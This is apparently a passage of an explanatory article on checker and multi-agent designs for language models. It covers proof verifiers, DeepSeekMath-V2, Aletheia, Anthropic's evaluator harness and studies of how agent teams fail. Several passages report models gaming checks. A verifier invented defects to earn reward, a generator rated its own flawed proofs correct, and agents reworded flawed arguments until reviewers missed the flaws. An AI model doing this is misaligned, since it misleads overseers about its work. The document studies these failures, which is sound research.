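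The researchers instead build two small formal languages for each task from fragments of the model's first attempts. They cut the fragments differently, so the same specification has a different structure in each language. The model writes the specification separately in each, and the system accepts it only if a solver, a program that decides logical questions, proves that the two versions mean the same thing. The next table compares this method with ordinary specifications in a single language on two sets of programming tasks. The correctness figures are averages over three settings: GPT-5.4 mini, and Qwen3.6-Flash with and without extended reasoning.

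| | One language | Two languages |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of wrong specifications with the same meaning, HumanEval+ | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| Pairs of wrong specifications with the same meaning, LiveCodeBench | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Accepted specifications that were correct, HumanEval+ | 52% (vote) | 60% |
| Accepted specifications that were correct, LiveCodeBench | 43% (vote) | 57% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, HumanEval+ | 73% (vote) | 30% |
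| Tasks with an accepted specification, LiveCodeBench | 49% (vote) | 9% |

A specification counts as "correct" here if it allowed every correct output in the tests and ruled out every faulty program. Shared errors became less common, but only slightly on HumanEval+. Some of the gain in correctness may also come from accepting far fewer tasks, probably the easier ones. Accepting fewer was still justified, because the vote accepted a specification for 73 per cent of the HumanEval+ tasks, while only 39 per cent had at least one correct first attempt.

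The check was more reliable when the two languages were required to differ in structure. When Dai and colleagues dropped that requirement and built each language from a separate half of the model's attempts, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15 per cent relative to the full method. Sometimes only one language could express the right answer, and sometimes both could express the same error. Even the full method sometimes approved a shared error, because both of its languages came from the same first attempts.

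Disagreement between the two languages can also reveal a fault in the task. One task was to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word, but the description didn't say what should happen if the word to look for was empty. Eight of the ten specifications in one language required "false" in that case, while all ten in the other required "true". A vote over ordinary specifications had produced "true", which matched the benchmark's answer but hid a choice that the user should have made.

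## What have working systems gained from separate checkers?

Developers of working systems usually add a checker along with tools, tests and much more computation, then publish one score for the whole system. A higher score may therefore come from dividing the roles, running tests or using extra computation. Most of the figures also come from the companies that built the systems. The value of an approval depends on the kind of check, since a model that reads a proof may be swayed by persuasive writing, unlike a program that tests every step.

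### Proofs that a program checks

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs as code. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results, however confident the proof's author is. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI published its Astra model's results on ten unsolved problems in mathematics and the theory of computing, each with a proof that Lean had checked. Outsiders can rerun these checks instead of relying on OpenAI's word that the proofs are valid.

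Lean can't check whether a formal statement captures the question a mathematician meant to ask. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced a Lean proof. The problem's published wording was vague at the time, and nobody was sure which interpretation Erdős had intended. A formal checker can replace the agent that looks for faulty steps, but someone still has to decide whether the result answers the question, which is the reviewer's job.

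### Checking equations as the model writes

One external check takes less computation but covers only part of the work. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) used a computer algebra program to check equations while a model was still writing its solution. Their system substitutes sample numbers for the variables in each finished equation and compares the two sides. If the sides differ, the system discards whatever the model wrote after the faulty line and adds a short message that begins with "Wait" and gives the two conflicting values. The model then continues from there and has to find the correction itself.

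The researchers tested three small open models on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, with five attempts at each. The last column compares answers the program flagged with answers from ordinary runs that it would have flagged.

| | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted | Gain on flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 10.2 points |
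| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 6.0 points |

The models used only 6 to 7 per cent more tokens, and no second model took part, so the gain can't come from dividing roles or from a large amount of extra computation. The wording of the message may explain some of it. Tsui found that the word "Wait" alone made models much more likely to correct themselves, and Elimelech and colleagues compared their method with uninterrupted writing. The check is also narrow, since it can catch a wrong sign but not a misread question or a correct calculation from a false premise.

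### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the check on its checker

Most mathematical proofs are written in prose, so a model has to read them to judge them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to do this. The verifier, which is the checker, reads a problem and a proof without a reference solution. It lists the defects it finds and gives the proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. DeepSeek first rewarded the verifier for matching scores from mathematical experts.

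That reward had a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing defects to justify it. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the defects in the verifier's report exist and support the score. After DeepSeek added this judgement to the reward, the average quality of the reports, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The reports seem to have become more faithful, but the verifier's scores for the proofs became no more accurate.

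DeepSeek's generator, which writes the proofs, tended to declare its own work correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The company's remedy was to make the generator mark its own proofs and to reward honest marks. Let $s$ be the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the generator's own score, and $q$ the quality of its self-assessment. The reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,q\,(1-|s'-s|)$$

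The generator gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for hiding it, and a higher one still for repairing it. If the proof is fatally flawed, the generator gets nothing for rating it perfect but up to 0.24 for reporting the flaw. If the proof has minor errors, a perfect rating earns at most 0.50 and an accurate assessment up to 0.62. A correct proof with an accurate assessment can earn the full reward of 1.

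For the hardest problems, one trained model both wrote and reviewed the proofs. It started with 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then used the reviews to revise the best proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 reviews or after 16 rounds. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs and found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

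DeepSeek did not run the same search without a verifier, so these results don't show how much of the success came from having so many attempts. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) comes closer to a fair comparison. Its procedure of repeated checking and revision solved five of the six IMO problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. When the researchers instead took the best of 32 solutions from each model, the models scored between 21.4 and 38.1 per cent, so extra attempts alone were not enough. However, the revisions may have used more tokens than the 32 attempts, and six problems make a very small test.

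Engineer's Codex's *Generate, Critique, Repair* describes a similar gain for MaxProof, a system from the company MiniMax. One model that wrote, criticised and repaired its proofs scored 35 out of 42 on the same IMO problems, compared with 27 for a single attempt. The newsletter attributes the gain to a deliberately strict verifier that rejects some good proofs to avoid rewarding bad ones. The comparison with a single attempt doesn't show how much of the gain came from the verifier and how much came from making more attempts.

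Checking a proof once with more reasoning may work better than checking it several times with less. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models judge individual steps of difficult mathematical solutions. More reasoning raised the score of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, from about 60 to 71 out of 100, while combining several shorter judgements made little difference.

### Aletheia's generator, verifier and reviser

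*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind. Its generator writes a solution in prose, its verifier looks for flaws, and its reviser makes repairs. The cycle continues until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches its limit on attempts. All three agents run on the same Gemini model.

The verifier checks the finished solution without the long reasoning that produced it. Feng and colleagues observed that the model could then recognise flaws it had missed while writing the solution. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer seem better supported than it is, which would also explain why a fresh context sometimes helps a checker.

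Google DeepMind compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, which uses the same base model and explores several ideas in parallel but lacks Aletheia's separate verification step. On 30 olympiad-level problems graded by human experts, Aletheia scored 93 per cent, higher than Deep Think at every amount of computation tested, even when Deep Think used more than Aletheia. Aletheia had no tools in this test, so web searches can't account for its lead.

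This is fairly good evidence that the structure helped, although it comes from the developer. Aletheia's computation varied from problem to problem, so its budget was only roughly comparable to Deep Think's. Aletheia also differed from Deep Think in its instructions and its reviser, and no experiment removed only the verifier.

A second comparison is biased toward Aletheia because Feng and colleagues chose 13 Erdős problems that it had already solved, which guaranteed it a perfect score. Deep Think solved only 8 of them, despite using about twice as much computation, but a second run of Aletheia might have missed some too.

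Aletheia's results on FirstProof show how much its runs can vary. FirstProof is a set of ten problems that academic mathematicians with no connection to AI companies released in February 2026. The problems came from their own research, and the solutions were not yet online. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia twice, with a different Gemini model each time. Both runs gave solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. For each of the six, most of the experts consulted judged at least one of the two solutions correct, which is the result Google DeepMind reports.

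Counting the two runs separately, only 9 of the 12 approved solutions were right. In one run, the system misinterpreted a problem that it solved in the other. In that other run, it gave defective solutions to two different problems. Someone who received only one of the runs would have had four or five correct solutions out of six, with no warning about which ones were wrong.

Google DeepMind (2026) calls Aletheia's ability to admit failure a key feature because it saved researchers time. On a private set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60 per cent of the questions, but more than 82 per cent of those answers were right. Its approval of an answer was much less reliable on open research problems. The next table shows the results of its attempts at 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as unsolved in December 2025.

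| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that Aletheia returned as possibly correct | 212 |
| Solutions that mathematicians could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |

The verifier cut the number of solutions people had to read by more than two thirds, but 68.5 per cent of the approved solutions that could be graded were fundamentally flawed. The difficulty of the problems was not the only cause, because Aletheia ran on an older and weaker Gemini model here than in the other tests. Feng and colleagues give no grades for the attempts that Aletheia withheld, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

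In 50 of the 63 technically correct solutions, Aletheia had interpreted the problem in a way that missed its intent and often made it trivial. Lean would have accepted a valid proof of the same trivial statement. Of the 13 useful answers, five identified already published solutions, and four more turned out to repeat earlier results. The other four solved all or part of an open problem, as far as the researchers could establish.

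### The AI co-mathematician

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system that Google DeepMind released to a small group of mathematicians. A coordinating agent divides a project into several lines of work and assigns agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Several reviewer agents then read each report. They can judge the argument, look up references and inspect the results of code. A report is complete only when all the reviewers approve it, and any code must also pass its tests.

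Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, tested the system on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and Google's developers saw neither. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mainly runs on. Newer models have since scored higher.

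Epoch's involvement makes the score more credible but doesn't explain the gain. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain to a combination of parallel lines of work, compulsory review and better tools. The system also had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on tokens, while Epoch's standard procedure for other models sets a fixed limit. Without a run that left out the reviewers, nobody can say how much of the 29-point difference came from review.

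In one of the developers' examples, a combinatorics problem, reviewers found several logical errors like those that simpler systems made, and other agents corrected them before the system answered. In another, the mathematician Marc Lackenby asked the system about an open problem in group theory. A reviewer agent found a gap in the system's proof, and the system marked the proof as incorrect. Lackenby read the proof and the objection, saw how to fill the gap, and used the system to complete the argument. A checker that returned only a rejection would have been much less useful to him.

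These are selected successes, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other users found the system less effective. The researchers also observed that an agent under pressure to satisfy the reviewers sometimes rewrote a flawed argument until the reviewers could no longer detect the flaw.

### An evaluator that uses the software

In March 2026, Anthropic published an account of a three-agent system that builds web applications. The account describes work by Prithvi Rajasekaran, whom InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* identifies as an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs. All three agents ran on Claude:

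- The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
- The generator writes the application, originally one feature at a time.
- The evaluator operates the running application through a web browser, as a user would, and also tests its database and its connections to other programs.

Before the generator wrote code for a feature, it agreed with the evaluator on what the finished work had to do. The evaluator then graded the result against several criteria and returned it with a list of faults if it scored low on any of them. Its check was more reliable than reading the code because whether a button works doesn't depend on a model's opinion, although a model still chose what to test and judged how serious each fault was.

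Rajasekaran separated the roles because agents tended to praise their own work, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The separate evaluator was also lenient at first. It found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work, and it tested only the obvious features. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and changed its instructions, and after several rounds its grading became reasonable. He found this much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. One likely reason is that a developer can make an evaluator stricter without making the generator more hesitant to build.

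The main comparison used Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, to build a program for making retro video games. Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* gives the cost of each attempt.

| | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | The game did not respond to the player |
| Three agents | 6 hours | $200 | The game was playable, with some faults |

The difference in quality was large, but each version was tried only once and judged by the person who built the system. The three-agent version also had a planner, which turned the request into 16 features. For the same $200, a developer could have run the single agent 22 times, or told it to play the game and fix whatever failed. Either test would have helped show whether the three-agent version needed a separate evaluator or just more time and a way to try out its work.

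Rajasekaran's earlier work on web page design suggests that the grading criteria themselves contributed. He gave both agents the same criteria, including originality and a coherent visual style. The generator's first designs, made before the evaluator gave any feedback, were noticeably better than designs made without the criteria. The evaluator's scores then generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a design from a middle round to the last one.

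Some parts of the system became unnecessary as the models improved. An earlier version regularly restarted the generator in a fresh context, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush to finish when it estimated that it was near its context limit. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so Rajasekaran dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6, he also stopped dividing the work into single features and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. He kept the planner because the generator built applications with fewer features without it.

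Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that a separate evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably, but still helped with harder ones. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. Anthropic notes more generally that agent systems contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date as models improve.

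### Dividing a review of financial documents

A reviewer of documents often has no program to run and has to rely on reading. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) tested whether dividing that reading among agents helps. Liu, a university researcher, fixed the documents, instructions and main predictions before the experiment. The study tests the argument for giving each agent a narrow task more directly than Song's experiment with planted errors did.

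Liu used 300 artificial credit assessments of about 1,100 words each, written by a program that recorded where it had placed each defect. In the single-agent version, one call to a model checked six requirements, such as whether every stated income matched and whether the sums were right. In the team version, three calls to the same model checked two requirements each, with the same document and wording. The agents had no tools and did not communicate. To match the team's number of calls, Liu also ran the single agent three times and combined its verdicts in two ways.

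Each cell in the table gives the miss rate followed by the false alarm rate.

| | Single agent | Team of three | Three full reviews, majority | Three full reviews, any objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 38.7% / 16.0% | 26.7% / 25.4% | 41.1% / 14.0% | 14.6% / 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 20.8% / 4.7% | 16.6% / 7.6% | 16.0% / 4.8% | 4.4% / 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.5% / 1.3% | 12.3% / 2.5% | 15.7% / 0.3% | 7.1% / 2.9% |
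| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.6% / 0.0% | 0.9% / 1.3% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.1% |

On the first three models, the team missed fewer defects but raised more false alarms. The average of its success rates on defective and correct items changed by no more than 2 points on any model. The narrower tasks therefore seem to have made the reviewers stricter but not much better at distinguishing defective items from correct ones. Sonnet had almost no defects left to find, so dividing its work could only add errors.

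The team did help with defects that came with a plausible excuse. One document listed a monthly income of NT$37,000 but used NT$31,700 to test whether the applicant could afford the loan, with the explanation that overtime had been left out. The requirements did not allow that change. On the first three models, the team found 8 to 10 percentage points more of these defects than the single agent, although the gain was not statistically significant for the smallest model.

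Some false alarms arose because an agent couldn't see what the others were checking. Sonnet's income checker flagged a sentence that correctly added a housing allowance, which fell under another agent's requirement. When Liu showed every agent the full list of requirements and said that other reviewers would handle the rest, Sonnet's false alarm rate fell from 1.3 to 0.3 per cent and Haiku's from 2.5 to 1.3 per cent. The two Qwen models showed no clear improvement. The original rates may overstate the problem, because many of the Haiku team's false alarms identified a real defect but listed it under the wrong requirement.

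For the Claude models, three full reviews were a better use of the extra calls than the team. When an objection from any one review was enough, the three reviews found more defects, and the average of their success rates on defective and correct items was higher by 2.4 points for Haiku and 1.1 points for Sonnet. This comparison matches the number of calls but not the tokens, since the three reviews used about three times as many tokens as one review and the team used 2.2 times as many. The Qwen comparison is less reliable because Liu used more random sampling for the repeated reviews.

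More false alarms can still be worth accepting if missed defects are expensive. Let $p$ be the share of items with a defect, $\Delta H$ the increase in the share of defects found and $\Delta F$ the increase in the false alarm rate. The team's errors cost less than the single agent's when

$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed defect}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} > \frac{\Delta F}{\Delta H}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

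For Haiku, the first fraction on the right is 0.22. In Liu's documents, 37 per cent of the items had a defect, and the team did better if a miss counted at least 0.4 times as much as a false alarm. If only 2 per cent of items had a defect, which is closer to ordinary work, a miss would have to count about 11 times as much as a false alarm for the team to do better. At that lower rate, one of the two ways of combining three full reviews had a lower weighted error than the team at every ratio Liu tried, from 1 to 200.

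The results also depended on Liu's instruction to the agents in the main experiment to decide each requirement once and not return to it. Without that instruction, on 100 of the documents, the Qwen3.5 27B team found almost no more defects than the single agent, and its false alarm rate was 12.3 points higher. Haiku's team did better without the instruction, so no single way of dividing the work suited every model.

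Liu's team of agents had no reviewer to examine their objections. Liu also describes *Dude*, a system that looks for differences between research papers and their code. Without a filter, its team of agents found 75.0 per cent of the discrepancies, up from 58.7 per cent for a single agent, but the share of its reports that were correct fell from 91.5 to 74.2 per cent. A filter that examined the reports afterwards restored that share. In *OptArgus*, which checks mathematical models of planning problems, a team with a judge and a final ranking step passed 85 per cent of the defect-free models, compared with 64 per cent without the ranking step and 48 per cent for a single agent. Liu notes that such extra stages can also make a team catch fewer real defects, so a reviewer that removes false alarms also needs to be tested for how many correct objections it removes.

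## How do role-divided teams fail?

A team with a good proposer and a good checker can still deliver bad work, because requirements get lost between agents and one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's starting point. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied such failures by collecting 1,642 traces (full records of what a team's agents wrote and did) from seven agent systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. Newer models have since replaced the ones those systems used.

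Human experts first read 150 traces and sorted the failures into 14 types. Their agreement on the labels reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After comparing a language model's labels with the experts', the researchers used the model to label the full set.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
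| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Excluding early stopping, weak or missing verification accounts for 17.3 per cent of failures. One trace can contain several failures, so these shares don't show how many tasks a better checker would have saved. The table lists ignoring a requirement at the start as a design failure, but a checker that compared the finished program with the user's request could also have caught it. Single agents can also repeat steps and ignore requirements, so some of these failures have little to do with teamwork.

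Cemri and colleagues tested two remedies on ChatDev, using a small set of programming tasks. Clearer rules about roles, such as who could end a conversation, raised the success rate from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent. The second remedy, which sent work back until a senior agent confirmed that the review comments were resolved, up to a fixed number of rounds, had a success rate of 40.6 per cent. More than half the tasks still failed, and the researchers concluded that the failures need more complex solutions.

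### The task gets lost in handover

Suppose a coordinating agent shortens the Open Library bug report to "add the missing identifier to the search fields". The proposer can follow that instruction exactly and still leave the identifier out of the reply to the user. A checker that receives the same shortened report has no basis for flagging the omission.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists types of failure in teams where each agent keeps a private context and learns about the others' work only from what they send it. One type is scope distortion, in which the delegated task no longer matches the original. Another is delegation without integration, in which an agent hands out work but doesn't use what comes back, as would happen if nobody in the bug-fix team read the checker's report. Private contexts do prevent some failures, such as the loss of a shared conversation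 history.

A handover can also fail because of formatting. AgentVerse, an older system, first has a model recruit a set number of agents and list them in a fixed format. *MASLab* (2025) reports that with Qwen2.5-14B, a small and superseded model, format errors caused 57 per cent of the incorrect results on a mathematics test and 53 per cent on MMLU-Pro. In those cases, the team never produced an answer. An ordinary program can detect such errors immediately and request the message again.

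Lost requirements are harder to detect, because the shortened task description still reads well. A simple remedy is to give every agent the original request along with its own instructions. Liu tested a similar approach on credit assessments. It reduced false alarms for the Claude models but not clearly for the Qwen models.

### The checker tests the wrong thing

In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed its checks because the code compiled. No agent had tested it against the rules of chess, and it failed when run. The same thing could happen in the Open Library repair if the checker tested only whether the search fetched the new identifier. The test would pass, but the user still wouldn't see the identifier.

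Running code is only as useful as the test a model chooses, and repeating a badly chosen test makes the team more confident without giving it new information. A developer can reduce this risk by having the checker write its tests from the user's request before it sees the patch, so that the patch doesn't influence what it tests. The ChatDev experiment changed the whole review process, so it doesn't show how much improving the tests alone would help.

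Pitre and colleagues recommend different checks for different work, such as recalculating figures, testing code on unusual inputs, and comparing claims with documents. Of these, they tested only access to documents, and it helped considerably.

### The reviewer relies on an earlier approval

A reviewer that reads "no defects found" in the checker's report may accept it without inspecting the work. The team then has two approvals but still passes every error the checker missed.

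*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure in a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

Agreement can also make agents less responsive to later evidence. In the failed discussions that Pitre and colleagues studied, agents that had agreed too early were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result, and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction, as agents at the same stage of other discussions. Both were still fairly uncommon, at 12 and 17 per cent respectively. Early agreement may not be the cause, since it may be more common on questions that agents handle badly.

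Reasoning errors appeared in 35 per cent of successful discussions and 35 per cent of failed ones. Agents were labelled as keeping a mistaken view of the problem in 60 per cent of failures and 8 per cent of successes, the largest difference between the two groups. The instructions for labelling failed discussions assumed a failure, which probably exaggerates that gap. Still, a team can succeed despite a mistake if an agent acts on the correction.

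One remedy, which none of these experiments tested, is to give the reviewer the checker's evidence but withhold the checker's verdict until the reviewer has reached its own. Pitre and colleagues tested a program that tries to predict premature agreement one round ahead from changes in the agents' answers and confidence. Its predictions were correct for 66 per cent of discussions, compared with the 56 per cent it would have got right by never giving a warning. They did not test whether acting on the warnings would improve the answers. Adding a supervisor to the team reduced switching back and forth between answers but not the overall failure rate.

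### The best member gets averaged out

A reviewer can also make the result worse by giving weight to every opinion. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of language models performed worse than their best member, even when the researchers told the agents which one was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views instead of giving the expert more weight.

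Suppose four agents estimate the chance that a patch is safe. A security specialist says 10 per cent, and three generalists say 80 per cent. The average is 62.5 per cent, so a reviewer that accepts any patch averaging above 50 per cent approves one that the specialist would have stopped. With seven generalists at 80 per cent, the average rises to about 71 per cent.

Averaging isn't always a mistake, because independent errors partly cancel out. Let $\sigma_e^2$ be the expert's average squared error and $\sigma_o^2$ that of each other agent. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the average of $n$ agents has a squared error of

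$$\frac{\sigma_e^2 + (n-1)\,\sigma_o^2}{n^2}$$

This is smaller than the expert's own error only when $\sigma_o^2 < (n+1)\,\sigma_e^2$. In a team of four, the average beats the expert if the others' typical error is less than about 2.2 times the expert's. If the three non-experts all make the same error, their errors don't cancel one another, and the limit drops to about 1.3 times. Language models often share errors, so a team that averages its members' views can easily do worse than its expert.

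Teams could address this by weighting each agent according to its record on similar tasks, but a team that defers to one member depends on that member being both competent and honest. Pappu and colleagues also found that compromise protected teams against an agent that was trying to mislead them.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes agents that were supposed to reach consensus but settled near the midpoint of their estimates. It also describes a related case in which mutual criticism made agents with a correct minority view give it up.

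### The checker invents defects

A checker told to find faults may treat an empty report as a failure and list things that only might be wrong. Training can also lead a checker to report false defects. DeepSeek found that its verifier could earn a reward for giving the right score even if it made up the defects.

Telling reviewers to look for faults may make them doubt correct work. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers who were told to find bugs gave lower estimates of success even to working patches, and Wang and colleagues' "aggressive" reviewers often objected to correct answers. Neither experiment measured how many more false alarms the instructions alone produce.

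False alarms become a bigger problem as the work improves. With $p$ as the share of right answers, $f$ as the false alarm rate and $m$ as the miss rate, the share of objections that are false is

$$\frac{p f}{p f + (1-p)(1-m)}$$

The table applies this to 100 answers, using the earlier checker that rejects 10 per cent of right answers and accepts 30 per cent of wrong ones.

| Right answers before the review | Correct objections | False objections | Share of objections that are false |
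|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 28 | 6 | 18% |
| 90 | 7 | 9 | 56% |
| 98 | 1.4 | 9.8 | 88% |

The checker is equally skilled in every row, but the proposer should usually act on its objections in the first row and ignore them in the last. A second or third review of the same work therefore tends to produce a larger share of false objections than the first, because earlier rounds have removed many of the real defects. The remaining defects may also be harder to find, which would raise the miss rate and, with it, the share of false objections.

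Repeating the review also gives a checker more chances to object to a correct answer. If any one of $n$ independent reviews can reject the answer, and each has a false alarm rate of $f$, the chance of a false rejection is $1-(1-f)^n$. At a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, that chance is 27 per cent for three reviews and 41 per cent for five. Even at 1 per cent, 64 independent reviews, the number DeepSeek used for each proof, would reject 47 per cent of correct proofs.

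Liu's repeated reviews by Claude Haiku 5.5, a current model, show a trade-off between false alarms and missed defects. Accepting an objection from any one review raised the false alarm rate. Requiring two reviews to agree lowered that rate but let more than twice as many real defects through.

A developer can also make the checker prove its objections. For code, the checker could supply a test that fails because of the reported defect, and another program could run that test. When a test isn't possible, a second agent can judge whether the defect exists, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier did in training, with some success. In either case, the developer should tell the checker that "no defects" is an acceptable result.

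### Right work gets revised until it is wrong

A false alarm does little harm if the proposer can reject it, but it can be harmful if the proposer has to change something in response. Wang and colleagues compared single answers with answers that the same model had reflected on and revised, using five models, all now outdated. Revision lowered accuracy in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and test. GPT-4o-mini fell from 43.3 to 37.7 per cent on GPQA, and GPT-3.5 from 73.3 to 67.0 per cent on GSM8K. Revision also raised some scores, including a Llama model's on GPQA, from 47.7 to 56.3 per cent, so developers need to measure the effect for their own model and task.

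Suppose that when the proposer revises a right answer, it spoils the answer 10 per cent of the time. If the checker has to name a defect in every round, only 59 per cent of right answers survive five rounds, assuming the team never repairs a spoiled answer. With the same proposer, about 99 per cent survive if the checker may approve the work, raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, and ends the process with its first approval.

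Agents are more likely to abandon a right answer on some tasks than on others. In the agent discussions Pitre and colleagues studied, when the first majority was right, agents lost the right answer about 17 per cent of the time on questions of ethical judgement, but only about 3 per cent on MMLU. One possible reason is that a calculation or document can rarely settle an objection to an ethical judgement.

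The meta-reviewer in Wang and colleagues' system can prevent a needless change by accepting an answer despite a reviewer's objection. The full system usually scored higher than reflection, but it also used several more agents, and the researchers did not test the meta-reviewer separately. Teams that write code have a simpler safeguard, which is to keep the earlier version unless the new one passes a test that the old one failed and still passes every test that the old one passed.

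### Nobody stops

A team can go on forever even when each agent behaves sensibly. The checker reports a minor fault, the proposer changes the code, and the checker finds another in the change. In Cemri and colleagues' traces, agents that repeated steps or didn't stop when they should have accounted for 28 per cent of failures, compared with 6 per cent for stopping too early.

The problem also occurs outside experiments. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents in working systems, including runaway loops and unlimited retries.

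The usual remedy is a limit on rounds or spending, enforced by a program outside the team. ChatDev's improved version and Wang and colleagues' procedure both used such a limit, but neither experiment compared different limits, so the best number of rounds is unclear. A limit prevents endless work, but the result may still be unacceptable. A team that reaches the limit should therefore return its result as unapproved, or the user may assume it was approved.

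### What a coordinator changes

The failures above come from teams with many different designs, which makes it hard to say whether another structure would have avoided them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared structures more directly. They gave a single agent and four kinds of team the same tools, instructions and total budget for reasoning:

- Independent agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
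- In a centralised team, a coordinator divides the task, cross-checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets agents talk to each other.

The first tests covered financial analysis, office tasks, web research and planning in Minecraft. A later version added software repairs and command-line work, bringing the total to 260 combinations of model, structure and task. The most capable of the nine models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded. The table shows average success rates, some calculated from the reported percentage changes.

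| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Minecraft planning | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Every kind of team beat the single agent at financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news, and the coordinator can combine their findings. But in Minecraft, each action depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents then used much of their shared budget on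 messages.

In this study, independent agents "amplified" errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with a coordinator by 4.4. These factors are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the traces. Measured by failed tasks, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Across the first four kinds of task, the single agent succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time, the team with a coordinator 46.3 per cent, and the independent agents 37.0 per cent. The independent agents did not vote on their answers, so their poor result is weak evidence about self-consistency.

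The coordinator reduced some errors. With a coordinator, agents left out necessary earlier information in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 24.1 per cent for independent agents and 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for the single agent. Contradictions also became less common. But the team needed almost four times as many turns as the single agent, which under a fixed budget left less reasoning for each part of the task. The hybrid team needed six times as many turns as the single agent, and 12.4 per cent of its errors were coordination failures, compared with 1.8 per cent for the team with only a coordinator.

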